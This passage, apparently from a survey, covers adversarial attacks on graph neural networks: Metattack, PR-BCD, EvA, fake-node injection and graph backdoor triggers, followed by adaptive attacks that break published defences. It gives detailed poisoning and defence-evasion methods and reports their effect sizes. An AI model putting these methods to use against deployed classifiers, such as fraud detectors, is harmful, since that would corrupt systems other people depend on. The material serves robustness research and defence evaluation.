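In the usual Cora experiment, the training graph includes the test papers. Adding a false citation to a test paper before training therefore changes both a test input and the training data. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues found that the distinction between evasion and poisoning fit their setting poorly. They treated poisoning as the more realistic case because a transductive model has to be trained on the graph it classifies.

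In the poisoning attack on support vector machines, the validation and test images were clean, so all the harm came through the trained model. Nettack's altered links, however, remain in the graph when the retrained GCN classifies the target, so they affect both the model's weights and the calculation of the target's scores.

In tests by Ngo and colleagues on Cora, altering one edge caused errors on 30% of targets when the GCN kept its original weights (evasion) and on 33% after retraining (poisoning). With five edges, the figures were 64% and 63%. As a rough estimate, then, the altered edges did most of their harm without any change to the weights. This explains how Nettack can succeed at poisoning without calculating the effect of training, the step that makes poisoning hard in other settings.

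The word "poisoning" came to be used more loosely. Takahashi uses it in a title for changes to a neighbour's features, but the attack works on a GCN whose weights are already fixed, so it is evasion in the usual sense.

In their transductive evasion experiments, Dai and colleagues trained their GCN on the complete clean graph and deleted a link afterwards, so a defender could have defeated the attack by classifying a stored copy of that graph. Gosch and colleagues point out that a test-time attack is, strictly speaking, an inductive problem, because the model must classify a graph that differs from the one it trained on. In these experiments, the attacker's changes are the only difference. They argue that resistance to evasion matters most when the graph can also change for legitimate reasons, such as new papers and citations.

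## Graph-wide attacks, injected nodes and graph backdoors, 2019 to 2026

Nettack and RL-S2V each aim at one chosen node, which suits a fraudster who wants a single account to look honest. An attacker who wants to make the whole model useless has to cause as many errors as possible with one shared budget of edge changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack that does this, now usually called Metattack. Zügner and Günnemann also tried running Nettack on one random node after another, but it had not finished after three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs.

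### Metattack

The attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the model, and may add or remove edges. The changes must pass Nettack's degree test and may not leave any node without edges. The attacker wants a model trained on the altered graph to make as many errors as possible on the unlabelled nodes.

Nettack avoided the inner problem of poisoning by keeping its surrogate's weights fixed. Metattack instead treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. Researchers already knew how to improve hyperparameters by differentiating through the training process, and Metattack uses the same calculation to make the trained model worse. It works as follows:

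1. Train a surrogate on the original graph and use it to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes, since the attacker doesn't have the true ones.
2. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it on the current graph for 100 steps, storing the weights at each step.
3. Measure the trained surrogate's loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the guessed labels, and calculate how that loss would change with each entry of the adjacency matrix.
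4. Flip the edge that promises the largest rise in the loss and that the rules permit.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The quantity in step 3 is the meta-gradient. If training takes T steps and ends with weights θ_T, it is

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T)(dθ_T/dA)

The first term is the harm an edge does when the finished model classifies the nodes, and the second is the harm it does by changing the weights. The attack finds dθ_T/dA by unrolling training, which means differentiating through all 100 updates. Muñoz-González and colleagues had used much the same method to poison emails and images.

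An edge is either present or absent, so Metattack uses the meta-gradient only to rank flips. A flip's score is the meta-gradient if the edge is absent, and its negative if the edge exists. If the meta-gradients are 0.3 for an absent edge and −0.5 for an existing one, the scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so Metattack deletes the existing edge.

The table shows a GCN's error rate on the unlabelled nodes after training on a graph with 5% of its edges changed. The random attack, DICE, uses all the true labels to remove links within classes and add links between them.

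| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges changed | about 400 | about 190 | about 840 |
| No attack | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Metattack | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

Metattack therefore lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.9, 6.1 and 16.1 percentage points. On Citeseer, the GCN became less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the links. The damage depended heavily on how many edges the attack changed. On Cora-ML, changing 1% of edges raised the error rate only to 17.0%, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. The attack also transferred unevenly to other models. It raised DeepWalk's error rate from 5.3% to 59.0% on PolBlogs but did not raise it on Citeseer, where DICE did.

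To find the source of the harm, Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, then tested weights trained on the clean and poisoned graphs. A GCN with weights trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. With weights trained on the poisoned graph, it was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore works mainly by corrupting the weights, whereas Nettack's edges do most of their harm without retraining.

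About 80% of Metattack's changes were insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes. That pattern can't explain why Metattack is so strong, because DICE, a weaker attack, follows it too. Zügner and Günnemann compared the new edges with the original ones by degree, centrality and how far apart their endpoints had been before the attack, and found no clear difference that a defender could use.

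### Poisoning embeddings

Metattack uses class labels, but some graph models learn without them. DeepWalk, for example, takes random walks through the graph and gives each node an embedding, a short list of numbers. Nodes that often occur close together on these walks get similar embeddings. A developer can then use the embeddings for several tasks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) set out to damage the embeddings themselves.

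An attacker can't differentiate through the sampling of random walks. Earlier work had shown, however, that DeepWalk in effect compresses a matrix computed from the graph, and that the error of the best compression can be calculated without training. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimated how one flip changes this error from its effect on the graph's eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue λ with eigenvector u, adding an edge between nodes i and j changes λ by about

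2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)

and removing one changes it by the same amount in the other direction. In a sample of 20,000 possible flips on Cora, the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for a gradient-based version. Adding 6% more edges to PolBlogs reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings by more than 23%. The attack also transferred, though less strongly. Removing 500 chosen edges from Cora lowered the F1 score of a DeepWalk classifier by 5.2% and that of a GCN by 2.3%.

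### Edge flips as probabilities

Metattack chooses edge flips one at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) considered all flips together by giving each pair of nodes a probability of flipping the edge between them. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so the attacker can use projected gradient descent, as in attacks on images. The main version attacks a model with fixed weights, so it is an evasion attack.

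After each gradient step, the attack makes the probabilities fit the budget by subtracting the same amount from all of them and setting any negative results to zero. Suppose the budget is one flip, and three possible flips have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1. At the end, the attack draws 20 random sets of flips from the probabilities, discards those that exceed the budget and keeps the most harmful of the rest. In this example, each draw has a 24% chance of including both remaining flips and exceeding the budget.

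With 5% of edges changed, the attack raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to as much as 37.1% on Citeseer. A greedy attack that flipped one edge at a time reached 25.2% and 34.6%. Metattack reached only 22.7% and 31.2%, but it chooses edges to disrupt training, and the model was not retrained. Its smaller effect therefore doesn't show that a trained GCN is safe from graph-wide evasion. The results also weaken the earlier conclusion that gradient methods are poorly suited to graphs.

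To attack a model that can retrain, Xu and colleagues alternated between updating the flip probabilities and updating the model's weights. This version did about as well as Metattack, with error rates of 30.8% on Cora and 39.6% on Citeseer, compared with Metattack's 29.6% and 39.7%. The researchers warned that the alternating procedure may itself produce poor weights, so some of those errors may not be due to the attack.

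### Spending a shared budget

In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that attacks on large graphs often raised the average cross-entropy without lowering accuracy, because they used much of their budget on nodes that the model already misclassified. All nodes in a graph-wide attack share one budget, so an edge change used on a misclassified node is unavailable elsewhere. An image attacker has a separate budget for each image and therefore loses nothing by pushing a misclassified image further from its correct class.

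The slopes of the losses explain this. The table shows how fast four losses grow for a two-class model as the true class's lead over the other class shrinks. The lead is the margin in logits, so a negative lead means an error.

| Lead of the true class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Carlini and Wagner's margin | Tanh of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
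| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.001 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the node in the first row, which is already badly misclassified. Carlini and Wagner's margin ignores nodes that are already misclassified but weights confident and narrow predictions equally, so an attack can waste its budget on nodes it will never flip. Masked cross-entropy counts only nodes that are still classified correctly and gives more weight to those with narrow margins. On PubMed, a greedy attack using it reduced accuracy twice as much as one using ordinary cross-entropy.

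However, masked cross-entropy hardly helped projected gradient descent. Once a node crosses the decision boundary, it no longer contributes to the gradient, and the next projection may remove the edges that moved it. The node can then alternate between being classified correctly and incorrectly. The tanh loss avoids this by continuing to push a node that is only just misclassified.

### Graphs with millions of nodes

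The relaxed attack stores a probability for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. On PubMed, which has 19,717 papers, it needs about 20 GB. The table compares the memory that larger graphs would need for the full adjacency matrix alone with the memory needed for a list of existing links.

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of links |
|---|---|---|---|
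| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| OGB-arXiv (papers) | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers 100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

Geisler and colleagues therefore designed an attack, PR-BCD, that works on one random block of possible edges at a time. It updates the probability of flipping each edge in the block, keeps the edges whose probability stays above zero, and replaces the others with new random ones. If too many survive, it drops the least likely so that half the block is always new. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing edges and fine-tunes the probabilities of those that remain. Memory use depends on the size of the block, not on the square of the number of nodes.

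The attack never considers most possible edges. On OGB-arXiv, Gosch and colleagues ran it for 400 rounds with blocks of 3 million possible edges, so it covered at most 1.2 billion of about 14 billion pairs, or 8%. This can be enough because many different edges do similar harm. On Cora-ML, with 10% of edges changed, a GCN had 64.5% accuracy under PR-BCD and 66.2% under the version that stores every pair. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) also uses the block method for poisoning, following an earlier attack, Meta-PGD.

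Large graphs turned out to be at least as vulnerable as small ones. On Products, changing about 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores links. On Papers 100M, a local attack on PPRGo, a model designed for large graphs, succeeded for about 90% of targets when the attacker could change a quarter as many links as the target had. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the model, and 2% of the links in Products is more than a million, so the figures are a better measure of the model's worst case than of what a real attacker could do.

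### Evolution instead of gradients

PR-BCD remained the standard strong attack for several years, but it relies on gradients, which can be misleading because edges can only be added or removed whole. *EvA*, a 2025 attack by Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with many random attacks, each a list of edges to flip, and measures the model's accuracy under each one. It then combines the attacks that reduce accuracy most. With a budget of four flips, (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h) might produce (a, b, g, h). Random mutations then replace some edges in the new lists, favouring edges attached to nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

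The search minimises accuracy directly, so it needs neither a substitute loss nor access to the model's weights. The table shows a GCN's accuracy under the two attacks in the inductive setting.

| Graph and share of edges changed | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Cora-ML, 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Cora-ML, 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |
| PubMed, 10% | 55.5% | 42.9% |

On average, EvA reduced accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. On Cora-ML, when the attacker could not greatly increase any node's number of links, EvA lowered the GCN's accuracy to 56.1% at a 10% budget, compared with 64.4% for a version of PR-BCD that Gosch and colleagues had designed for that limit on links.

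Dai and colleagues had already used genetic search in 2018 as a baseline for RL-S2V, with poor results. Akhondzadeh and colleagues traced the improvement on Cora-ML to two changes. At a 10% budget, a basic genetic search left accuracy at 76.9%. Better-aimed mutations alone reduced it to 68.8%, and replacing the loss with accuracy as the objective alone reduced it to 48.3%. Both changes together gave the 42.0% in the table. The choice of objective mattered more than the mutations, as it had in Geisler and colleagues' work.

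Interactions between edges seem to explain part of EvA's lead over PR-BCD. In attacks on single nodes, PR-BCD did better when only one edge flip was allowed, while EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes of Cora-ML and EvA failed on two.

EvA does not always outperform PR-BCD on large graphs. On OGB-arXiv with 1% of edges changed, accuracy was 66.9% under EvA and 66.3% under PR-BCD. EvA reduced it to 61.1% only after Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the target nodes into groups and attacked one group at a time. Splitting the targets also strengthened PR-BCD, but EvA remained the stronger attack.

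EvA's results mean that robustness figures based on PR-BCD were too high, by 16.5 points for the GCN on Cora-ML at a 10% budget. EvA's own figures are probably too high as well, because its attacks kept improving with more computing time or memory. PR-BCD had not improved noticeably with larger blocks or more steps, which could easily have suggested that it had found the worst attack. EvA needs a very large number of queries, which matters little to a researcher testing a model but could stop an attacker who has to query somebody else's system.

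### Fake accounts instead of edited links

All of these attacks edit links between existing nodes, but an attacker rarely controls both ends of a link. Creating new accounts is often easier. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds a limited number of nodes, gives each a limited number of links, and chooses the nodes' features within the range found in the data.

That last limit still allows a fake node to be more extreme than any real one. In the earlier fraud example, a fraudster and two accomplices each score +1, and the most honest-looking customer scores −3. A fake account that has the most honest-looking value for every feature might score −6. One link to it brings the fraudster's average down to (1 + 1 + 1 − 6)/4 = −0.75. A link to the most honest-looking real customer would bring it down only to 0.

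*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, proves that against a linear GNN with no defence, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best attack that edits the graph. In place of each false link between nodes u and v, the attacker can add a node w, link it to both, and choose w's features so that the prediction for u is the same as it would be with the false link. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage. The comparison somewhat favours injection, because it counts a new node as one change even though the node adds two links.

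The freedom to choose features also makes the attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of two nodes by the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. They proved that each step of optimising w's features either reduces w's similarity to its target or leaves it unchanged. Real neighbours tend to resemble each other, a property called homophily, so a defender can cut links between dissimilar nodes. Under idealised assumptions about the features, this defence makes an injection attack derived from edge additions no more harmful than those additions.

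Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker a reason to preserve similarity. For each injected node u, they calculated h_u, the similarity between its features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. The attacker now minimises

L_atk − λ × (average h_u over the injected nodes)

where L_atk falls as the model's errors increase and λ sets the importance of similarity. The table shows the highest accuracy that any defence based on similarity achieved under two injection attacks. PGD links the new nodes at random and TDGIA picks vulnerable targets. Computers is a network of products that people buy together.

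| Attack | Cora | Computers | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
| PGD | 83.1% | 84.9% | 68.2% |
| PGD with the similarity term | 52.6% | 79.3% | 55.4% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 88.3% | 64.5% |
| TDGIA with the similarity term | 57.0% | 74.8% | 49.4% |

A network that ignored the links scored 61.8% on Cora, higher than the defended graph models scored under the new attacks. Increasing the term's weight λ weakens the attack on an undefended GCN. The original attacks had looked strong only because nobody was checking for dissimilar neighbours. Defences that added this check then seemed to work, but only against attackers who had not prepared for it.

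### Triggers made of nodes

Graph backdoors went through a similar cycle. The first targeted models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker picks a few random nodes in some of the training graphs, replaces the links among them with a fixed pattern, and changes those graphs' labels to a chosen target. Adding the pattern to a new graph can then make the trained model predict that target, just as a sticker on a stop sign triggered the BadNets backdoor.

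In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied backdoors in models that classify single nodes. Their trigger is a group of up to three new nodes, such as fake accounts on a social network. Before training, the attacker attaches triggers to some existing nodes and labels those nodes as a chosen class. False labels may be easy to plant where a platform relies on users to report malicious accounts. After training, the attacker can get any new node assigned to the chosen class by attaching a trigger to it, without computing a separate set of edge flips for that node.

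They first tested an earlier attack called GTA, which generates a different trigger for each node, on OGB-arXiv. Its success rate was 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes, 62.4% with 240, and 94.8% with 2,400, which is about 1.4% of the papers in the network. Accuracy on ordinary papers stayed at 65.6%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on clean data. But removing the 10% of links whose endpoints were least similar reduced the attack's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4% and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

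Dai, Lin and colleagues designed their own attack, UGBA, to survive this defence. Every link inside a trigger, and the link that attaches the trigger to the graph, must join nodes whose similarity is above a set threshold. UGBA also clusters nodes to choose which ones to poison, since poisoning many near-identical nodes wastes the budget. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) had already reduced the trigger to a single ordinary-looking node, which the attacker activates by linking it to the target.

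*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that UGBA still places too few limits on the trigger nodes' own features. A fake account could therefore have high cosine similarity to its neighbour but a combination of features that no real account would have.

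## Graph defences and how they fared against adaptive attacks, 2019 to 2026

Many early defences for graph neural networks relied on a property that separated the false edges added by attacks such as Nettack from real ones. Researchers tested these defences against the same kinds of attack, but an attacker who knew about a defence could choose false edges without that property. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) tested seven popular defences against attacks tailored to each one, and most were little or no more robust than an ordinary GCN. Researchers working on images had found the same problem with their own defences several years earlier.

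### What the defences assume

Jaccard-GCN (2019) assumes that real neighbours have similar features. Before training, it computes the Jaccard coefficient of each pair of linked papers, which is the number of words they share divided by the number that occur in either. Two papers with 20 words each, eight of them shared, have a coefficient of 8/32, or 0.25. It then deletes every link whose coefficient is at or below a threshold. GNNGuard (2020) makes a similar comparison at each layer of the network. It measures the cosine similarity between linked nodes' current representations, ignores links with a similarity below 0.1, and gives more weight to more similar neighbours.

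SVD-GCN (2020) relies on Nettack's false edges mainly affecting the fine detail of the adjacency matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns and measures the strength of each. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns, for example the top 50, to form a low-rank approximation, which should remove most of the false edges' influence.

ProGNN (2020) learns a cleaner graph while it trains the GCN. It starts from the given adjacency matrix and adjusts the entries to reduce the classification loss. Extra terms penalise a graph that differs greatly from the original, has many links, has a high-rank adjacency matrix, or joins nodes with different features.

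RGCN (2019) represents each node by a mean and a variance instead of fixed numbers, and gives less weight to values with a high variance. This helps only if tampered values have a high variance. GRAND (2020) randomly blanks out the features of some nodes during training, averages features over neighbourhoods of several sizes, and trains an ordinary network to give the same answer for every random version. Learning to handle missing neighbours this way should also make the network less sensitive to a few misleading ones.

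Soft-Median-GDC, which Geisler and colleagues published alongside their PR-BCD attack in 2021, replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median. In the earlier fraud example, two false links added two scores of −3 to the three genuine scores of 1, which lowered the average from 1 to −0.6. The median is still 1, so the attack would fail. A third false link with a score of −3 would lower the median to −1, and the model would then classify the fraudster as honest. A median therefore protects the model only while genuine scores outnumber false ones.

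An exact median is awkward to train with, so Soft-Median-GDC uses a weighted average that favours neighbours close to the median. If the weight falls as e^(−distance), the two scores of −3 get a weight of 0.018 each, and the average is 0.95. With three scores of 1 and three of −3, all six are equally far from the median of −1, so the average is also −1.

### Designing an attack for each defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences published at major conferences and in journals, and sorted them by whether they change the graph, the training or the network's architecture. They then picked representatives of the main categories, usually the most cited, before running any experiments. Their attacker could only add or remove edges but knew everything about the data, the model and the defence. They recommend six steps for designing such an attack:

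1. Work out how the defence functions, since different defences call for different attacks.
2. Try simple attacks, such as edges found against a related model, or a greedy search that tests every single flip near the target.
3. Attack the defended model itself with gradients, starting with a quick one-step attack and moving on to PGD.
4. Replace or remove any component that gives useless gradients while searching for the attack, then restore the full defence for the final test.
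5. Choose a suitable loss, such as the margin for a single node or the tanh of the margin for the whole graph.
6. Tune the attack's own settings.

For poisoning, the team combined Metattack's gradient through training with the flip probabilities of Xu and colleagues. Metattack can't take back a flip, but the new attack, Meta-PGD, can revise all its choices at every step:

P ← Π[P + α ∇_P loss(f(A + P; θ trained on A + P))]

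P holds the signed changes to the adjacency matrix A, each with a size between 0 and 1. α is the step size, and Π scales the changes back to fit the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues found Meta-PGD slightly stronger than Metattack overall, though not in every case. Meta-PGD sometimes stalled when it started from the unaltered graph, and in those cases it worked better when it started from changes found against another model.

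The work needed to attack each defence varied widely. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to choose links that the filter keeps. The attack on ProGNN required several adjustments. At first, the altered graphs did damage only when the victim trained with the same random seed as the attacker's model. The researchers solved this by training several models with different seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step.

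### How SVD-GCN broke

The researchers took three days to develop a first working attack on SVD-GCN. Nettack used up its budget on edges that the defence's low-rank approximation then removed. Using gradients worked no better, because a tiny change to the graph can greatly alter the gradient of the decomposition. The researchers needed a simple way to predict which added edges would survive the approximation.

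Each row of the adjacency matrix lists one node's links and can be treated as a point in space. Adding a link from node i to node j moves point i along dimension j. The low-rank approximation keeps only the part of this movement that fits its strongest patterns. If v₁(j), …, v_r(j) are the weights of node j in the r patterns it keeps, the surviving share is

P_jj = v₁(j)² + … + v_r(j)²

These shares add up to r over all nodes. The version of Cora-ML in this study has 2,485 papers, so with r = 50 the average share is 0.02. But the strongest patterns usually put most of their weight on a few nodes. Suppose a much-cited paper has a share of 0.9 and two ordinary papers have 0.02 each. The attacker scores a link by the average share of its two ends, which gives 0.02 for a link between the ordinary papers and 0.46 for a link from either of them to the much-cited one.

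During the search, the attacker leaves the approximation of the original graph fixed and multiplies each proposed change by its score W:

approximation of (A + changes) ≈ approximation of A + W × changes

This formula has stable gradients and steers the search towards links that will survive. The final test uses the real decomposition. The attack mostly added links to well-connected nodes, which had about 20 links on average. In the graph-wide attacks on most other models, the average was about two.

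SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 9% when attackers changed 5% of edges after training, and to 24% when they changed 2.5% before training. An ordinary GCN kept far more of its accuracy. This is probably because SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation of the graph weakens the genuine links of ordinary papers as well as false ones, leaving little to offset a false link to a much-cited paper.

SVD-GCN's designers had tried an adaptive attack of their own, but it was too weak a test. They took the edges chosen by Nettack and replaced the strongest patterns in those changes with patterns from the clean graph. This produced small fractional links throughout the graph, which an attacker with a budget of whole edges could not make. Even with this advantage, it did much less damage than the 2022 attack.

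### What was left of the seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared models across attack budgets using a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as a baseline. The MLP ignores the graph, so its accuracy stays the same however many links the attacker changes. If a graph model's accuracy falls below the MLP's, the defender would do better to discard the links. The score, called RAUC, is the area between the graph model's accuracy curve and the MLP's flat line, up to the budget at which they cross. It is 0 for a model no better than the MLP and 1 for perfect accuracy. The table shows the scores for graph-wide attacks on Cora-ML.

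| Model | Evasion, attack designed for a GCN | Evasion, adaptive attack | Poisoning, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| GCN, no defence | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

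Every defence appeared to help against edge changes designed to attack a GCN. GNNGuard ranked second in that test, but second to last against an attack adapted to it. Across all the experiments, which also covered attacks on single nodes, adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average. Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN against graph-wide attacks, and most of the others made little difference.

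GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage, though less than their designers had reported. On Cora-ML, Soft-Median-GDC had a clear lead against evasion but none against poisoning, while GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. The tests used small citation networks because most of the defences could not run on much larger graphs.

The comparison favoured the defences in two ways. The researchers retuned most of the defences to improve their robustness, although they did the same for the GCN. They also note that many people had spent years refining attacks on GCNs, while the attacks on the defences were new. Further work on these newer attacks would therefore probably lower the defences' scores more than the GCN's.

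No single set of altered edges defeated every defence. In attacks on single nodes, deletions made up about 2% of the changes against a GCN, but 14% against GNNGuard and 17% against Soft-Median-GDC. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing the test is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included graphs altered specifically to defeat it.

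### Adversarial training that memorised the answers

The 2022 study left out adversarial training, the method that had worked best for images. Mujkanovic and colleagues considered it an open question whether the method worked for graphs, because the reported gains seemed to come from self-training instead. In self-training, a developer trains a model on the labelled nodes, uses it to guess the labels of the others, and trains a new model on all of them.

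Gosch and colleagues confirmed this suspicion in 2023. In the usual transductive experiment, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. Self-training guesses their labels from the clean graph, before the attacker has changed anything, and trains a new model on these mostly correct guesses. When the researchers tested self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora, self-training accounted for most of a GCN's gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust.

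Gosch and colleagues then demonstrated an extreme case of the flaw by training a more flexible network, GPRGNN, with self-training and against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant however many edges an attacker changed afterwards, because it had learned to ignore the links and output the guessed label it had memorised for each paper's words. This is a learned version of the trivial defence that stores the clean graph. They also proved that, when an attacker can change the graph only after transductive training, combining the stored graph with the most accurate classifier is an optimal solution to the problem adversarial training tries to solve.

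In the inductive setting, the model can't have memorised the test papers' labels, so it has to learn a way of combining neighbours that also works for new papers under attack. Self-training is harmless here because the guessed labels cover only papers outside the test set.

A GCN has little freedom to learn such a rule, since its formula fixes how neighbours mix. GPRGNN instead computes

Z = softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H)

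H holds scores based only on each node's own features, and Â is the GCN's mixing matrix. Training sets the coefficients γ, which determine how much the model relies on nodes at each distance. If only γ₀ is nonzero, the model ignores the graph. Under adversarial training, the coefficients can adapt to the attacker's changes.

### Limits on changes to each node

The strength of the attack used in training also matters. A budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML is about 400 edges, yet most papers in the dataset have fewer than three links. PR-BCD limits only the total number of changes across the graph, so it can replace a paper's entire neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues found that it often gave papers more false links than they had real ones. After such training, GPRGNN almost ignored the links, which makes it robust to false links but no longer much use as a graph model.

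They therefore designed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also gives each node a budget. After each gradient step, it goes through the proposed flips from most to least promising and accepts a flip only if the graph's budget and the budgets of both nodes have room for it. This greedy rule approximately solves a knapsack problem, like the one facing the spammer in the 2004 filtering game. In most of the experiments, a node's budget was half its number of links, rounded down, so a paper with four links could take part in two changes. A paper with one link had a budget of zero, and the attack could affect it only by changing links between other papers.

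The table shows accuracy on Citeseer in the inductive setting. The attacks targeted each trained model, with a budget of 25% of the test papers' links. Adversarial training used LR-BCD attacks.

| Model | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
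| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

Combining a flexible network with adversarial training worked far better than either alone. The combination lost 3.6 points of accuracy under LR-BCD, compared with 26.7 for the GCN, with no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. These are averages over three random splits, with standard errors of up to about five points, so small differences between models mean little. On PubMed, the hardened GPRGNN fell from 80.5% to 74.7% under LR-BCD, while the GCN fell from 77.4% to 52.8%.

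The results were less clear on Squirrel, where neighbours often belong to different classes. Under LR-BCD, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 15.8% for the GCN, from 40.0% to 28.4% for an ordinarily trained GPRGNN, and from 37.8% to 33.8% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the improvement over the GCN came from the choice of model, and adversarial training slightly lowered clean accuracy. On the much larger OGB-arXiv graph, adversarial training roughly doubled the number of changes an attacker needed to push GPRGNN's accuracy below an MLP's.

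This is the best evidence that adversarial training can work on graphs, but the same team designed the training, the attack and the test. Networks also did best against the kind of attack used to train them. EvA later found more damaging attacks than LR-BCD on an undefended GCN, so the reported accuracies of the hardened networks are probably too high as well.

### Robust averaging with a cut-off

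Soft-Median-GDC held up better than most defences in the 2022 tests, but it still failed against large attack budgets. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied why. They showed that it rests on the same statistical principle as the models TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, which performed about equally well in their tests despite looking quite different.

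The principle is easiest to see as a pull that each neighbour exerts on a node. Let y be the distance between their representations. In an ordinary average, the pull is proportional to y, so the most extreme neighbour has the most influence. In the three median-like models, every neighbour pulls with the same strength, whatever its distance. One extreme neighbour can then do little, but each false link adds another pull, and enough of them will move the node. Hou and colleagues designed a network called RUNG in which the pull is

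1 − y/γ if y is less than γ, and 0 otherwise

With γ = 3, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has a pull of 0.83, and one at distance 4 has none. So in the fraud example, accounts that score −3 would have no effect on a fraudster who scores +1, however many there were. An attacker has to use accounts that resemble the fraudster, and the attacks on RUNG did shift towards links between similar nodes.

The table shows how many of the targeted nodes in Cora-ML each model classified correctly under adaptive evasion attacks. The attack budgets are relative to each target's number of links.

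| Model | No attack | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, ignores the links | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| NoisyGNN | 82.5% | 47.8% | 36.1% | 4.1% |
| HANG | 83.1% | 60.1% | 39.5% | 5.6% |
| Soft-Median | 80.0% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.7% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

RUNG is the only model in this test that was evaluated by its own designers. The test includes the newer defences HANG and NoisyGNN, which helped against moderate attacks but almost completely failed once an attacker could make twice as many changes as the target had links. RUNG resisted far better, but its advantage over the MLP had vanished by a budget of 50%, so under strong attacks it mainly avoids being misled by the graph and gains nothing from it. Under graph-wide attacks, RUNG was barely better than Soft-Median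 at a budget of 10% (75.7% versus 75.5%) and clearly better at 40% (65.1% versus 58.1%), where the MLP scored 65.0%.

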